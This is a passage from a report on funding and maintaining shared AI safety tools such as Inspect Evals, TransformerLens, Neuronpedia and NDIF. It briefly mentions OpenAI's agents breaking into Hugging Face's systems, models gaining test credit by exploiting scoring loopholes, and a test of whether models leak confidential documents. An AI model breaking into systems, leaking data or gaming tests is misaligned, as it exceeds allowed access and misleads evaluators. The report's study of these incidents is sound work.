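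Lewars also worries that funders will overlook tools that deserve support. Suppose each funder has a 30 per cent chance of missing such a tool. If there is only one funder, the tool fails 30 per cent of the time. If three funders look separately, all three will miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. The improvement is this large only if their mistakes are unrelated, and he concedes that new foundations might hire from the same small circle of people with the same views.

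Lewars doubts that any large organisation can more than double its grants each year. Coefficient gave just over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, so if new AI fortunes bring in tens of billions, much of the money could wait to be granted. He adds that one organisation is unlikely to be good at assessing both $100 million and $100,000 grants, because they call for different timetables and attitudes to risk. This matters most for software maintenance, where most requests are at the lower end.

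But few people can judge technical grants, and new foundations would probably recruit them from existing ones. Peter Favaloro, who works on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its work in that area for a year or two. He also said that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also says there are too few grantmakers. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, has an interest in the matter because grants fund most of its work and most of the organisations on its job board. The staff numbers in the table are consistent with a shortage. Coefficient employs 70 of the 109 people listed, while the OpenAI Foundation has two people for an expected $250 million.

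Having several funders also requires coordination. Lewars acknowledges that two funders sometimes accidentally give large sums to the same organisation, and that preventing this takes time. For a neglected library, the opposite mistake seems more likely, with each funder assuming that another is paying.

The objection Lewars takes most seriously is that more funders make it more likely that one of them pays for something harmful. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one in effect decides, and that person is often wrong. If each funder has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging a dangerous project and backing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 23 per cent with five funders and 54 per cent with fifteen. Lewars replies that he wants a handful of large funders who consult one another, and expects fewer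 than fifteen. He also points out that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

That reply is reasonable but incomplete, because comparing notes helps only if a funder will hold back when the others object. The risk of funding a harmful project is small for the upkeep of existing tools, though, because such projects usually do harm by introducing something new, and a grant to repair a public software library introduces very little. Funders could therefore be less strict about who pays for maintenance than about who pays for new methods.

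Lewars also has a stake in the outcome, as he says, because he advises donors and manages a small fund that would benefit if funding were less concentrated. His argument is strongest on the danger of relying on one organisation's judgement and finances. It is weaker on maintenance, since a field with five large funders could still have nobody paying to maintain a given library. Maintainers would gain more from a modest fund with a clear duty to pay for upkeep than from another large foundation with no particular interest in it.

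### Money from AI companies and their staff

Any new large funders will probably get their money from AI companies' shares. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI hold an IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public. The $40 billion covers giving to every cause, not just AI safety.

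Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. Staff giving could also be large, though many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that a programme for early employees matched donations at three to one, and that about half of the company's employees take part in donation matching.

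Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits a further 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. At the IPO valuation, that would be about $75 billion. The company says its research on AI safety and interpretability will stay inside the business because it has commercial as well as public value. The fund will allow other kinds of giving, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits, payments to particular groups of people, and help for workers whom AI displaces. A maintainer of safety software could apply to such a fund, but nothing in the announcement suggests it would give such work priority.

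Gains from older AI investments may not go to safety either. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that some of Coefficient's gains will pay for mosquito nets.

Companies sometimes give support as product credits, which can help researchers run experiments but can't pay maintainers to review code. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), for example, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's own product, for research on the safety of open-weight models.

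### A fall in AI share prices

More donors with AI fortunes would raise the effective number of funders, but those funders would not be independent of one another. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors, and *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reposts a New York Times report that his stake was expected to be worth billions. Olson values the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent of OpenAI at about $130 billion. A crash in AI shares would reduce the wealth of Moskovitz, the OpenAI Foundation, and Anthropic's founders and staff at the same time.

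Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose, say, 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. Chen suspects that Tallinn's fortune is also heavily exposed. One commenter put the chance at "not that low" and reported an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Another wondered whether safety funding would matter less in that case, because AI progress would presumably have slowed.

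An 80 per cent fall in OpenAI's value would cut the OpenAI Foundation's stake to about $26 billion. That is 26 times the $1 billion the foundation plans to give to all causes in 2026, so a crash need not stop its grants. Donors who have promised most of their fortunes but not yet sold their shares are in a weaker position, as are the projects counting on them. Donors can reduce the risk by selling some shares early and setting the money aside for multi-year grants.

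### Whether company money affects findings

Company money can influence research even when nobody asks for a particular result. A group that hopes for a second grant may choose a question that is unlikely to embarrass the donor, or tone down a critical paragraph. Drug trials sponsored by the manufacturer reach favourable conclusions more often than other trials.

How far that comparison holds depends on the tool. Alignment audits and benchmarks that publicly grade models resemble drug trials, because a bad result can cost the sponsor sales. An interpretability library produces no verdict on a model. Company money could still affect it, for example if the maintainers added support for the sponsor's models first. Users can see that in the code and fork it, whereas they can't see a test that an auditor decided not to run. Maintainers of general software can therefore accept company money with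 less worry than auditors can.

It also matters how closely the donor is tied to the company. A former employee who has sold all their shares no longer gains if the company does well. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, holds a large stake in OpenAI and has nearly the same board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), written by critics of the company, counts only two of the foundation's eleven directors who do not also sit on the company's board. The critics' grades are opinions, but the overlap is a conflict of interest for a foundation that may soon be the third-largest funder of AI safety. An outside group that gets most of its income from the foundation would have reason to hesitate before publishing something that could lower OpenAI's value.

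Routing the money through a separate foundation helps, but an investigator that takes no money from the company under investigation may still rely on a donor with an interest in the result. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, as one of two outside investigators. Stan reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, so it did not depend on OpenAI for its income. But Coefficient's main donor, Moskovitz, holds a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival. That stake doesn't make Redwood's findings wrong, and Moskovitz has publicly worried that Anthropic, too, is moving faster than society can control.

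## Keeping evaluation software working

In autumn 2025 Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for AI models, had about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed. Government researchers in Britain and the United States relied on it, and the British government was paying for it. The funding gap was small, but the work of maintaining such a collection keeps growing.

### Inspect and Inspect Evals

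Different teams maintain Inspect, the framework, and Inspect Evals, the collection of tests that run on it.

JJ Allaire created the evaluation framework Inspect while at the UK AI Security Institute. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, cleared it for release as open source in May 2024, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*. The institute now develops it with Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists 116 releases in the year to 26 September 2026, or about one every three days.

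Allaire explained in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that organisations had been wasting work by each writing private versions of the same published tests, with nobody outside to check them. The institute therefore built Inspect Evals, a shared collection of tests, with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that it paid from January 2025 to manage the project. Generality Labs has since taken over as maintainer.

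| | Inspect | Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Software that runs tests | Tests that run on Inspect |
| Who holds the code | UK government's GitHub account | UK government's GitHub account |
| Who develops it | UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs | Generality Labs |
| Who pays | UK government, for the institute's share | The institute was the main payer in 2025; no current funder named |

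### Porting a test

MLE-bench measures how well a model can do machine learning work. Its tasks come from 75 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. Like most tests, it began as a paper with some code. Researchers usually write such code to produce one paper's results, and Arcadia Impact calls its quality "notoriously low". But users of Inspect Evals want to run a test on models that didn't exist when the paper came out, sometimes hundreds of copies at once, and to replace parts of it with their own.

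Porting a test means rewriting it to fit Inspect's division into dataset, solver and scorer. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Arcadia organised this work during the project's first eight months. Volunteers joined for five weeks, in groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager. Before coding began, each volunteer wrote a plan for the scoring and for checking the result, and the manager and another volunteer reviewed it. The volunteers then tested each other's ports on part of the data. Someone also read the logs to check that a strong model or a person could complete the tasks, since a broken tool can make a capable model look incapable.

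The main check was to run a leading model on the port and compare its score with the original's reference result. Contributors investigated any difference of more than 5 per cent. Abbas and colleagues say such differences were fairly common because many papers leave out details such as the model's temperature, which sets how random its answers are.

Running a whole test can be expensive, so contributors often used a random sample, spending at most $100 or covering 10 to 20 per cent of the data. Abbas and colleagues admit that this adds noise. Suppose a paper reports a score of 50 per cent on a 500-question test, and a contributor runs a flawless port on 100 of the questions. Even if the model answers each question the same way every time, sampling alone will put the score more than 5 points off about 22 per cent of the time. A faulty port that would score 42 per cent on the full test has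 about a 28 per cent chance of landing within 5 points of the reported score and passing, so the check can easily miss moderate errors, although it catches gross ones.

Adding new questions makes a score more precise than repeating the same ones does. A score varies partly because the model may answer the same question differently on another run, and partly because some questions are harder than others. Repeating every question *K* times divides the first kind of variance by *K* but leaves the second unchanged. For 100 questions drawn from a very large test, with a variance of 0.09 between runs and 0.16 between questions, one run gives a standard error of 5 points. Four runs reduce it to 4.3 points, while 400 different questions, at the same cost, reduce it to 2.5. Abbas and colleagues estimate the two variances by running 100 random questions ten times each, and stop adding repeats once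 the first is small compared with the second.

Comparing scores is least useful for tests in which a model has to use tools over many steps. Some of these tests have only a few tasks, and the model may fail them all. If the original test gave a score of zero because the tasks were hard, a port that gives zero because of a bug will match it, so contributors have to read the logs to find out why the model failed.

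The requirements later grew. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* requires a code review, a report on whether the test measures what its name suggests, and an analysis of transcripts from every model used. For larger runs, a random sample of 100 transcripts is enough. A human maintainer then reviews the code. The checklist recommends having AI agents do much of the preparation and advises contributors not to attempt it alone.

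### Repairing it when something else changes

MLE-bench needed a repair in February 2026 even though nothing in its maintainers' code had gone wrong. One of its Kaggle contests, about right whales, was no longer available, so the maintainers made the test skip it.

Other repairs are needed because software libraries change. When Hugging Face moved its dataset library to version 4.0.0, some tests in the collection stopped working. In release 0.30.0 of the collection, dated November 2026, a science test called SciKnowEval still can't run on the two newest supported versions of Python, because the collection installs one of the test's required libraries only on older versions. The same release requires a version of Inspect that was less than two months old, so anyone who wants the latest tests has to keep updating Inspect too.

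Pinning, which means recording the exact version of every library, prevents many of these faults. The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires it. But Inspect Evals put all its tests into one package, where only one version of a library can be installed, and two tests may need different versions. Users can instead pin the whole collection, as METR's *Running Evaluations* shows with a set-up that always fetches the same version of Inspect Evals. This keeps results comparable, but it also keeps any bugs in that version.

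Each repair also needs checking, and a one-line fix can easily take longer to check than to write. Abbas and colleagues report that maintainers had to repeat manual tests whenever a port changed, and call this a substantial burden.

### Tests that fail without stopping

A silent failure is more dangerous than a crash, which users notice, because the test still runs and produces a believable score but measures something else. Users of Inspect Evals told Arcadia Impact about badly configured tools, faulty questions, and models that got credit by exploiting loopholes nobody had spotted. Some users responded by checking the tests themselves, which brought back the duplicated work that the collection was supposed to end.

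If the tools in a hacking test are broken, a model fails challenges it could otherwise solve and looks less dangerous than it is. An evaluator who expected a low score has little reason to investigate.

Scoring code can also be faulty. Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment test places a model inside a fictional company and checks whether it will act against the company, such as by leaking confidential documents. According to Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, its port of the test deliberately handles one setting differently because of a fault reported in the original. Louis Thomson used an AI research tool called Prism to find a flaw in the test's built-in scorers. A flawed scorer gives no error message, so someone has to compare its results with what the model did.

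Even a sensible repair can mislead users who don't know about it. A week after dropping the whale contest, the maintainers raised a time limit in MLE-bench to six minutes. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses made-up but realistic scores to show how changing a test can distort comparisons between models. GPT-4o gets 90.9 per cent on the old version and GPT-5 gets 95.5 per cent on the new one, a difference of 4.6 points. The difference is 3.5 points when both models are run on the new version and 3.1 when both are run on the old one. So between a quarter and a third of the apparent progress came from changing the test. The rest could be chance, because the standard errors in the example are 4 to 7 points.

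Inspect Evals gives each test a version such as 3-A. The number goes up when an update could affect scores, and the letter changes when an update affects only how users call the test. To compare two models fairly, users must run both on the same version, so they may have to pay to run an older model again.

This works only if a maintainer knows that something has changed. An outside library, or Inspect itself, can alter a test's behaviour without anybody editing the test. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) records a fix so that when certain agents reach a limit, only that agent's work ends, not the whole test item. The fix is an improvement, but it could change a test's score while the test's version number stays the same.

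Mistakes in a shared collection also spread to tests built from it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, based its version of the hacking test Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals, so any faults in the original could have carried over. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this risk. But private versions have faults too, and fewer people look for them. Sharing is better as long as somebody has time to deal with the problems users report.

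### The autumn 2025 shortfall

By September 2025 Arcadia was running out of engineering time to maintain Inspect Evals. The collection had grown to more than 90 tests, and every new user or contributor brought more questions and more code to review. Arcadia aimed to respond to bug reports and proposed changes within three days, and to follow-up messages within 24 hours. Meeting those targets more than 80 per cent of the time took at least 68 hours of engineering, apparently per week, and Arcadia expected to have fewer than 45.

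Arcadia had asked the UK AI Security Institute to raise the project's staffing from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 3.0. The institute had its own budget constraints and funded only 1.2. Part of the cut came from a new requirement to include VAT, a 20 per cent sales tax, in the contract's total. That left £53,000 for September to November. Arcadia warned that without more money it would have to cut either engineering, which would practically stop most reviews and bug fixes, or the management that decided which faults to fix first.

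These figures come from Arcadia Impact's public appeal for money, and an applicant has good reason to describe a need as urgent. The institute had cut staffing by a fifth, a smaller gap than the one between 1.2 people and the 3.0 requested. Still, the 68 hours covered only prompt replies at the existing level of demand, not urgent requests or any work to prevent faults.

Arcadia asked donors on Manifund for $50,000 in bridge funding, which would bring the three-month budget to £90,000. The institute's contract supplied £53,000 of that, or 59 per cent. The project depended on the institute more than this share suggests, because the contract was the only continuing income and the rest was a one-off. The appeal names CAISI as a user but doesn't mention any payment from it.

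The appeal included praise from five of the institute's staff. One called the collection core to his research, and another said it had transformed his team's work. Yet the institute had just declined to pay for the staffing that Arcadia wanted. Researchers who depend on a tool don't necessarily control its budget, and a manager who does may see the request as just another contractor asking for more money.

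The $50,000 came from several regrantors. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from his regranting budget and wrote that a large funder should give the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Neel Nanda gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over. He also said that evaluations weren't his field and that he was relying partly on the endorsements. Hobbhahn knows the field much better, since Apollo tests AI models and builds its new evaluations on Inspect.

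At £90,000 a quarter, the project would cost £360,000 a year, or about $490,000 at the exchange rate implied in the appeal. That is a little over a quarter of Coefficient Giving's average public grant for AI safety in 2025. Large foundations normally consider requests well within this range, so the small size of the request is a weaker explanation here than it was for TransformerLens. A more likely explanation is that a foundation could reasonably assume the British government would look after a project the government had helped to start.

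Volunteers made up for some of the shortage. Anthony Duong, a software engineer, had 56 changes accepted across Inspect's repositories in seven months, including 28 to the framework and 25 to Inspect Evals. He estimated that a comparable job in industry would pay $15,000 a month, or $105,000 over the seven months. Hobbhahn supported him with two grants of $10,000. Duong worked the other five months unpaid while he looked for longer-term funding.

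### Moving new tests to a register

The bridge funding gave the project more time, but each new test still added to the work. On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting the code for new tests. By then it had more than 120 ported benchmarks, and its *About the Register* concludes that the project could no longer keep them all compatible and up to standard in a single package. Authors now keep a test in their own public repository and send the project a short file with its location. The project lists these tests in a register alongside the ones it hosts itself.

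The change prevents library conflicts for new tests. Users install each test separately, so two tests can rely on different versions of the same library, and an update to one test can't break another. Each entry in the register also points to one saved version of the author's code. If the author later changes the test, users of the register keep getting the old version until someone submits an update.

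It also greatly reduces reviewing. According to the Inspect Evals user guide, automatic checks confirm that the author's code exists and that the entry is complete. For a new test, or an important change to an old one, Anthropic's Claude then checks that the test appears able to run, that its description is accurate and that the code does nothing malicious, such as stealing passwords. The project's former quality standards are now recommendations. The project plans to show users how well each test meets them and let users decide how much that matters.

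The maintainers still have to look after the tests that were already in the package. For new tests, the author must now make repairs, compare the test with the original paper, and send an update when the register should point to a newer version. A well-funded team that uses its own test every week may do this anyway, and do it better than an outsider could. But many authors finish a doctorate or move on with their research group to the next paper, and fixing a two-year-old test does little for their careers. Arcadia had said in 2025 that test authors have too little incentive to do this work, which the register now assigns to them.

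If an author stops maintaining a test, users may not notice at first, because its register entry still points to code that once worked. The test breaks when a dataset moves or a company withdraws a model that the test uses as a judge, and it could fail without showing an error. The project can remove the entry, or someone can fork the code and register the fork if the licence allows it, but nobody has a duty to do either. If the author deletes the repository, the saved version that the register points to may disappear too.

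The number of abandoned tests could grow quickly. If 15 per cent of the remaining authors stopped maintaining their tests each year, nearly half of the tests registered in one year would have no active maintainer four years later. That rate is hypothetical, and AI coding agents may lower the real one by making repairs easier. The project could measure the real rate cheaply by running a few items from every registered test each month and publishing the date on which each test last worked. This would catch crashes but miss most failures that produce wrong results without an error message.

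A fully staffed central team was not a realistic alternative in 2026. The project had struggled to review 90 tests and could not have given several hundred the same care. A long review queue would have led authors to go back to publishing unchecked code on their own websites. The register at least lets users find a test and see which version they are running, but it doesn't replace central maintenance for the tests that matter most, such as those a government runs before a new model's release. Funders would do better to pay a maintainer directly for those tests than to hope that the original authors stay interested.

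### Generality Labs and outside contributions

Generality Labs now maintains both the older tests and the register. Its description of the project doesn't mention who pays for the work, so users can't tell from it whether Inspect Evals still depends on the institute or has a year's costs in reserve. Arcadia's finances are public only because it had to raise money from the public.

If Generality Labs closed, the institute could appoint another maintainer without first recovering passwords or persuading users to move, because the code remains in the government's account and the package still lists the institute as its author. The new maintainer would still have to learn why each test works as it does.

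The project has also become harder for outsiders to contribute to. After the register opened, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still welcomed repairs to existing tests from anyone and said to expect a review within a couple of days. By November 2026, Generality Labs was accepting repairs only from contributors it had approved in advance.

Generality Labs doesn't give a reason for the limit, but coding agents may be part of it. An outsider with an agent can produce a plausible repair in minutes, but a maintainer still has to check whether it changes what the test measures. The project also has its own agents, and the Inspect Evals documentation describes a workflow that finds the cause of a failing test and proposes a fix. A team with tools like that may find a log showing the fault more useful than an outsider's code.

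The limit may make it harder to find the next maintainer. Matt Fisher, the project's main senior engineer in 2025, joined Arcadia's engineering team as a volunteer in July 2024 and got a paid contract six months later. By then Arcadia had seen his work, and he knew the code. Generality Labs can still approve newcomers, but it will have to look for them more actively if strangers can no longer show their ability by fixing a bug.

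## Keeping interpretability software and services working

TransformerLens has changed its main maintainer twice, most recently in February 2026. Its maintainer has to adapt it to new model designs, work that the maintainers of an evaluation framework such as Inspect mostly avoid. Inspect sends text to a model and gets text back, so the model's internal design rarely matters. An interpretability library has to find particular numbers inside the model, and those numbers may be in a different place in a new design, or may not exist. Neuronpedia and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) have the same problem, and they also have servers to pay for.

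### Why each new model design creates work

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar blocks. Each block has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. An interpretability library places "hooks" at fixed points in the blocks, where researchers can copy or replace the numbers passing through. If a hook has the same name and meaning in every model, they can write an experiment for GPT-2 and repeat it on Llama.

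But model developers keep changing the design. Mixtral has several MLPs in each block and sends each token through only some of them. Mamba has no attention step, so attention hooks don't work on it.

TransformerLens originally handled this variety by rewriting every model to fit one common program. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this "a beautiful design in theory", because an experiment written once worked on every supported model. But someone had to rewrite each new model architecture by hand, and any difference from the original could be a bug. These bugs are hard to notice, because a slightly wrong copy can still write fluent text and produce believable activations. A researcher could publish a finding about the copy that isn't true of the real model.

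The usual check gives both versions the same text and compares their logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. Meyer, in *TransformerLens 2.0*, wanted to require this for every new model, but thought it was a lot to ask of contributors unless the project built a tool to do it. Large models were also hard to test routinely, since even the smallest Llama had seven billion parameters. Meyer considered testing on a tiny copy with random weights, which would show whether a change to the library had altered its results, but not whether those results were right for the real model.

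### Two changes of maintainer

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research. Anthropic had a good internal tool called Garcon, and Nanda writes in the TransformerLens documentation that he was "extremely frustrated" by the lack of anything similar outside the company.

By early 2024, many proposed changes to the library had long gone unanswered. Joseph Bloom, whom the project credits as its co-author, asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, to take over. Meyer started part-time in April, and within about a month the project had answered every waiting proposal and accepted around 30 changes from some 20 people. Volunteers had evidently been writing code that nobody was free to review.

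In 2025 Meyer requested $10,000 to $30,000 to work on a redesign that would make new models easier to add. In a later update on Manifund, Meyer reported that a test version covered 90 per cent of what people used the library for, and that full-time development had funding until the end of the year. The redesign took longer than that. In February 2026 Meyer needed to step back, and Jonah Larson, another software engineer, became the main maintainer. Larson released version 3 on 17 April. The release announcement doesn't mention who pays for Larson's work.

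The second handover went more smoothly than the first. Larson had worked with Meyer on several projects in an earlier job, followed the redesign since summer 2025 and contributed code since that autumn. Meyer was available to answer questions while Larson finished the release. But both successors got the job through someone they knew. If a maintainer left suddenly and knew nobody suitable, unanswered proposals could pile up again as they had before April 2024.

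### What the adapter changed

Version 3 uses each model's original code unchanged. Hugging Face's Transformers library already contains working code for most open-weight models, so TransformerLens now needs only an adapter for each model design. The adapter records which part of the original code is the attention step, which is the MLP and so on, and attaches hooks with standard names to those parts. Meyer included a general wrapper of this kind among three ideas when announcing version 2, but predicted that probably none of them would be the solution.

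The library covered about 200 models in version 2 and 9,000 at the launch of version 3, but the number of designs only about doubled, from roughly two dozen to 48. The average number of models per design rose from about 8 to nearly 190, presumably because an adapter works for every model with the same design, including many that differ only in their training.

A redesign like this is hard to fund, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose rewriting a model design takes 15 working days, writing an adapter takes three, and the redesign takes 240, including adapters for everything the library already supports. The redesign then saves 12 days on each new model design, so it takes 20 new designs to recover the time spent. A researcher who needs one new model would rather spend 15 days on it than 240 on the redesign. Free riding therefore holds back redesigns as well as routine upkeep.

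The adapter also creates new work, because TransformerLens now runs Hugging Face's code directly and a change to that code can break an adapter. The old design was less exposed to such changes because the library had its own copy of each model's code. At launch, version 3 also lacked the earlier option to split a model across several GPUs, which researchers need for the largest models.

Researchers who switch an old experiment to the new system can get different numbers without an error message. The old loader rearranged a model's weights in ways that kept its predictions the same but made its activations easier to interpret, while the new one leaves the weights as they are. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, one extra command restores the old behaviour, but researchers have to know about it. Code written for the old system still runs, but Larson intends to remove that system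 in the next major version because supporting old names and methods takes maintainers' time.

Larson is also building a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters. This is easier to automate than porting a test to Inspect Evals, where the reference score is often noisy, because Hugging Face's version of a model gives a reference output for any input. TransformerLens has checks that compare each adapter's output with that reference. But matching outputs don't prove that every hook is in the right place, because a mislabeled hook doesn't change the model's output. Someone who understands the model's design still has to check the hooks.

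### Neuronpedia's costs and funders

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created Neuronpedia in 2023 as a game in which players wrote explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. In early 2024 he dropped the game and turned the site into a research service. Its database had 11 models and more than four terabytes of data in March 2025, and the site now lists about 40 models and more than five terabytes. It hosts interpretability results from organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba.

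In early 2024 Lin asked donors on Manifund for $250,000 to run the site for a year. Servers and databases cost $3,000 to $5,000 a month, 14 to 24 per cent of the total. Another $3,000 a month was for contractors and other help, and most of the rest was for Lin's taxes and living costs. Lin did all the programming, design, repairs and fundraising, and worked more than 70 hours a week.

Lin has since withdrawn that request as out of date, and the server bill is probably much higher now, because the site runs models that need GPUs. In 2024 it had one small model, which could run on ordinary processors. Better software has offset some of the increase. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) describes interp-engine, which Neuronpedia built to run all its work. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large model, interp-engine can process text more than 40 times as fast as Hugging Face's library can.

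Creating the data is a separate cost. Decode Research, which runs Neuronpedia, asked on Manifund for a grant to generate 40 million "dashboards", each summarising one feature of a Google DeepMind model. It expected to spend the whole grant on computing. Once generated, the dashboards need only storage and a database.

Neuronpedia had spent all its grants by 9 February 2024, and its founder, Lin, was paying the bills personally. The Long-Term Future Fund later made a grant. The site stayed up because Lin could afford to run it for a while, but the owner of a service with a larger GPU bill might not be able to do the same.

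Neuronpedia now lists Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Some of the money has a common source. Open Philanthropy matched donations to the Long-Term Future Fund at two to one, according to the report *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). The same report announced stricter standards for interpretability grants because the field was attracting more money and jobs elsewhere. That reasoning may be sound for research, but research funding doesn't necessarily reach the shared tools.

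EA Funds is closing the Long-Term Future Fund and replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and about $1 million to start with. The old fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each on average. The new fund may support the same kinds of project, but Neuronpedia will have to persuade a team that was not involved in its earlier grant.

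Users are unlikely to fill a funding gap. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) states that there are no current plans to make money from the site. Its fiscal sponsor, the charity Ashgro, can receive donations for it, but Decode's public donation page lists only one donor.

Decode also maintains SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that split a model's activations into features. Neuronpedia relies heavily on SAELens. If Decode closed, researchers could lose both the database and the maintainers of software used to produce such data. The field's dependence on a few people extends beyond Decode. Bloom recruited Meyer for TransformerLens, created SAELens and helped turn Neuronpedia from a game into a research tool.

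### What Neuronpedia's open-source release protects

Decode published Neuronpedia's code and data on 31 March 2025, after pausing most other major changes for two months to prepare them. Anyone can now run a copy of the site, add their own models and data, and keep it private. Parts of it also work separately, so a developer can, for example, keep the web pages and replace the program that runs the models.

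The release protects the existing records well, provided that someone copies them while the originals are still online. Neuronpedia provides the storage for the public data, so an unpaid bill could remove both the website and the official download. Cloud storage has typically cost about $23 per terabyte a month, so a five-terabyte copy would cost roughly $115 a month, which a university library could afford.

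Running the code is harder than storing it. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) says the biggest risk is that outsiders can't use the code because it is too poorly documented or structured. At release, the project still needed automatic tests for all its services, and Lin expected the team to keep doing most of the work on new collaborations. Better documentation and AI coding agents may have reduced this problem since. But an outsider who took over in an emergency would still have to learn how several connected services work, and pay for GPUs meanwhile.

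The release also can't preserve the benefits of a shared site. Papers and blog posts link to particular features at neuronpedia.org, and those links would break if the address stopped working, even if five universities had copies of the data. Researchers would also have to decide which copy should receive new results. A copy of the 2026 records will be less useful in 2029, when most people will want to study newer models.

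### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Northeastern University runs NDIF for researchers who can't afford to run the largest open-weight models themselves. One of these, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. An H200, one of the GPUs that NDIF uses, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher would need at least six of them just to hold the parameters.

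NDIF loads a large model once and shares it among many users. They can first test their NNsight code on a small model on their own computers. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that some experiments occupy the shared model for only a fraction of a second. An ordinary supercomputer reserves whole machines for each job, so a researcher would have to reload the model each time, and the GPUs would sit idle between experiments.

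The service is free, but users need to work at a US institution or have a collaborator there. NNsight itself has no such restriction.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded Northeastern $9 million for the project and expects the work to help medicine, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields as well as AI safety. NDIF therefore has a much larger funder from outside alignment research than Neuronpedia or TransformerLens does. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) records a grant of $116,072 to the same university.

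The award runs from 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. NSF pays it in stages and had committed $6.2 million by August 2025. Spread evenly over four years, the $9 million comes to $2.25 million a year, nine times what Lin requested to run Neuronpedia in 2024.

NSF doesn't appear to have announced any money for NDIF after April 2028. NDIF might get later funding through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives American researchers access to computing, data and software. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes plans to turn the pilot into a permanent national service, and presents NDIF as one of the projects that use its resources. But this doesn't guarantee NDIF a place in NAIRR's future budget.

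NDIF needs both staff and GPUs, and it could lose one without the other. The GPUs belong to Delta, a supercomputing system at the University of Illinois that is also part of NSF's computing programme. If the grant ended but the GPUs remained available, nobody would be paid to maintain the software that shares them among users. If NDIF lost access to the GPUs instead, its staff could still improve NNsight, but users would have nowhere to run the largest models.

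A large safety funder could afford to take over, since running NDIF for a year costs only a little more than Coefficient Giving's average public AI safety grant in 2025, which was $1.8 million. But it would be a bigger commitment than most grants, because the funder would have to pay that amount every year. The funder would also need access to enough GPUs, which it might not get in time if the money arrived in April 2028.

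Neuronpedia also depends on NNsight. Its tool for tracing a model's reasoning steps uses a library called circuit-tracer, and Neuronpedia added support for Google's Gemma 3 models after circuit-tracer began to work with NNsight. If Northeastern's programmers left and NNsight stopped working with new models, Decode would have to repair NNsight or switch that feature to other software.

### What stops first when the money ends

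These times are rough estimates for a sudden loss of all funding, with no volunteer or new donor to step in.

| | TransformerLens | Neuronpedia | NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known or likely cost | A developer's time | Staff time and GPUs | GPUs and staff time |
| First thing to stop | Support for new model designs | Features that run a model live | Remote experiments |
| When users would notice | Within a few months | Within one or two billing periods | The day the GPUs become unavailable |
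| Still usable a year later | The last release, on older models | Copies of the code and data | NNsight, on users' own hardware |

An unmaintained library declines slowly enough that its funders may not notice. A researcher who saved the exact versions of TransformerLens and its dependencies could probably repeat an old experiment several years later. But within months, someone who wanted to study a model with a new design would find that the library didn't support it, and might write a private replacement or choose an older model instead. Download counts don't show either decision, so the library could look healthy while fewer people used it for new work.

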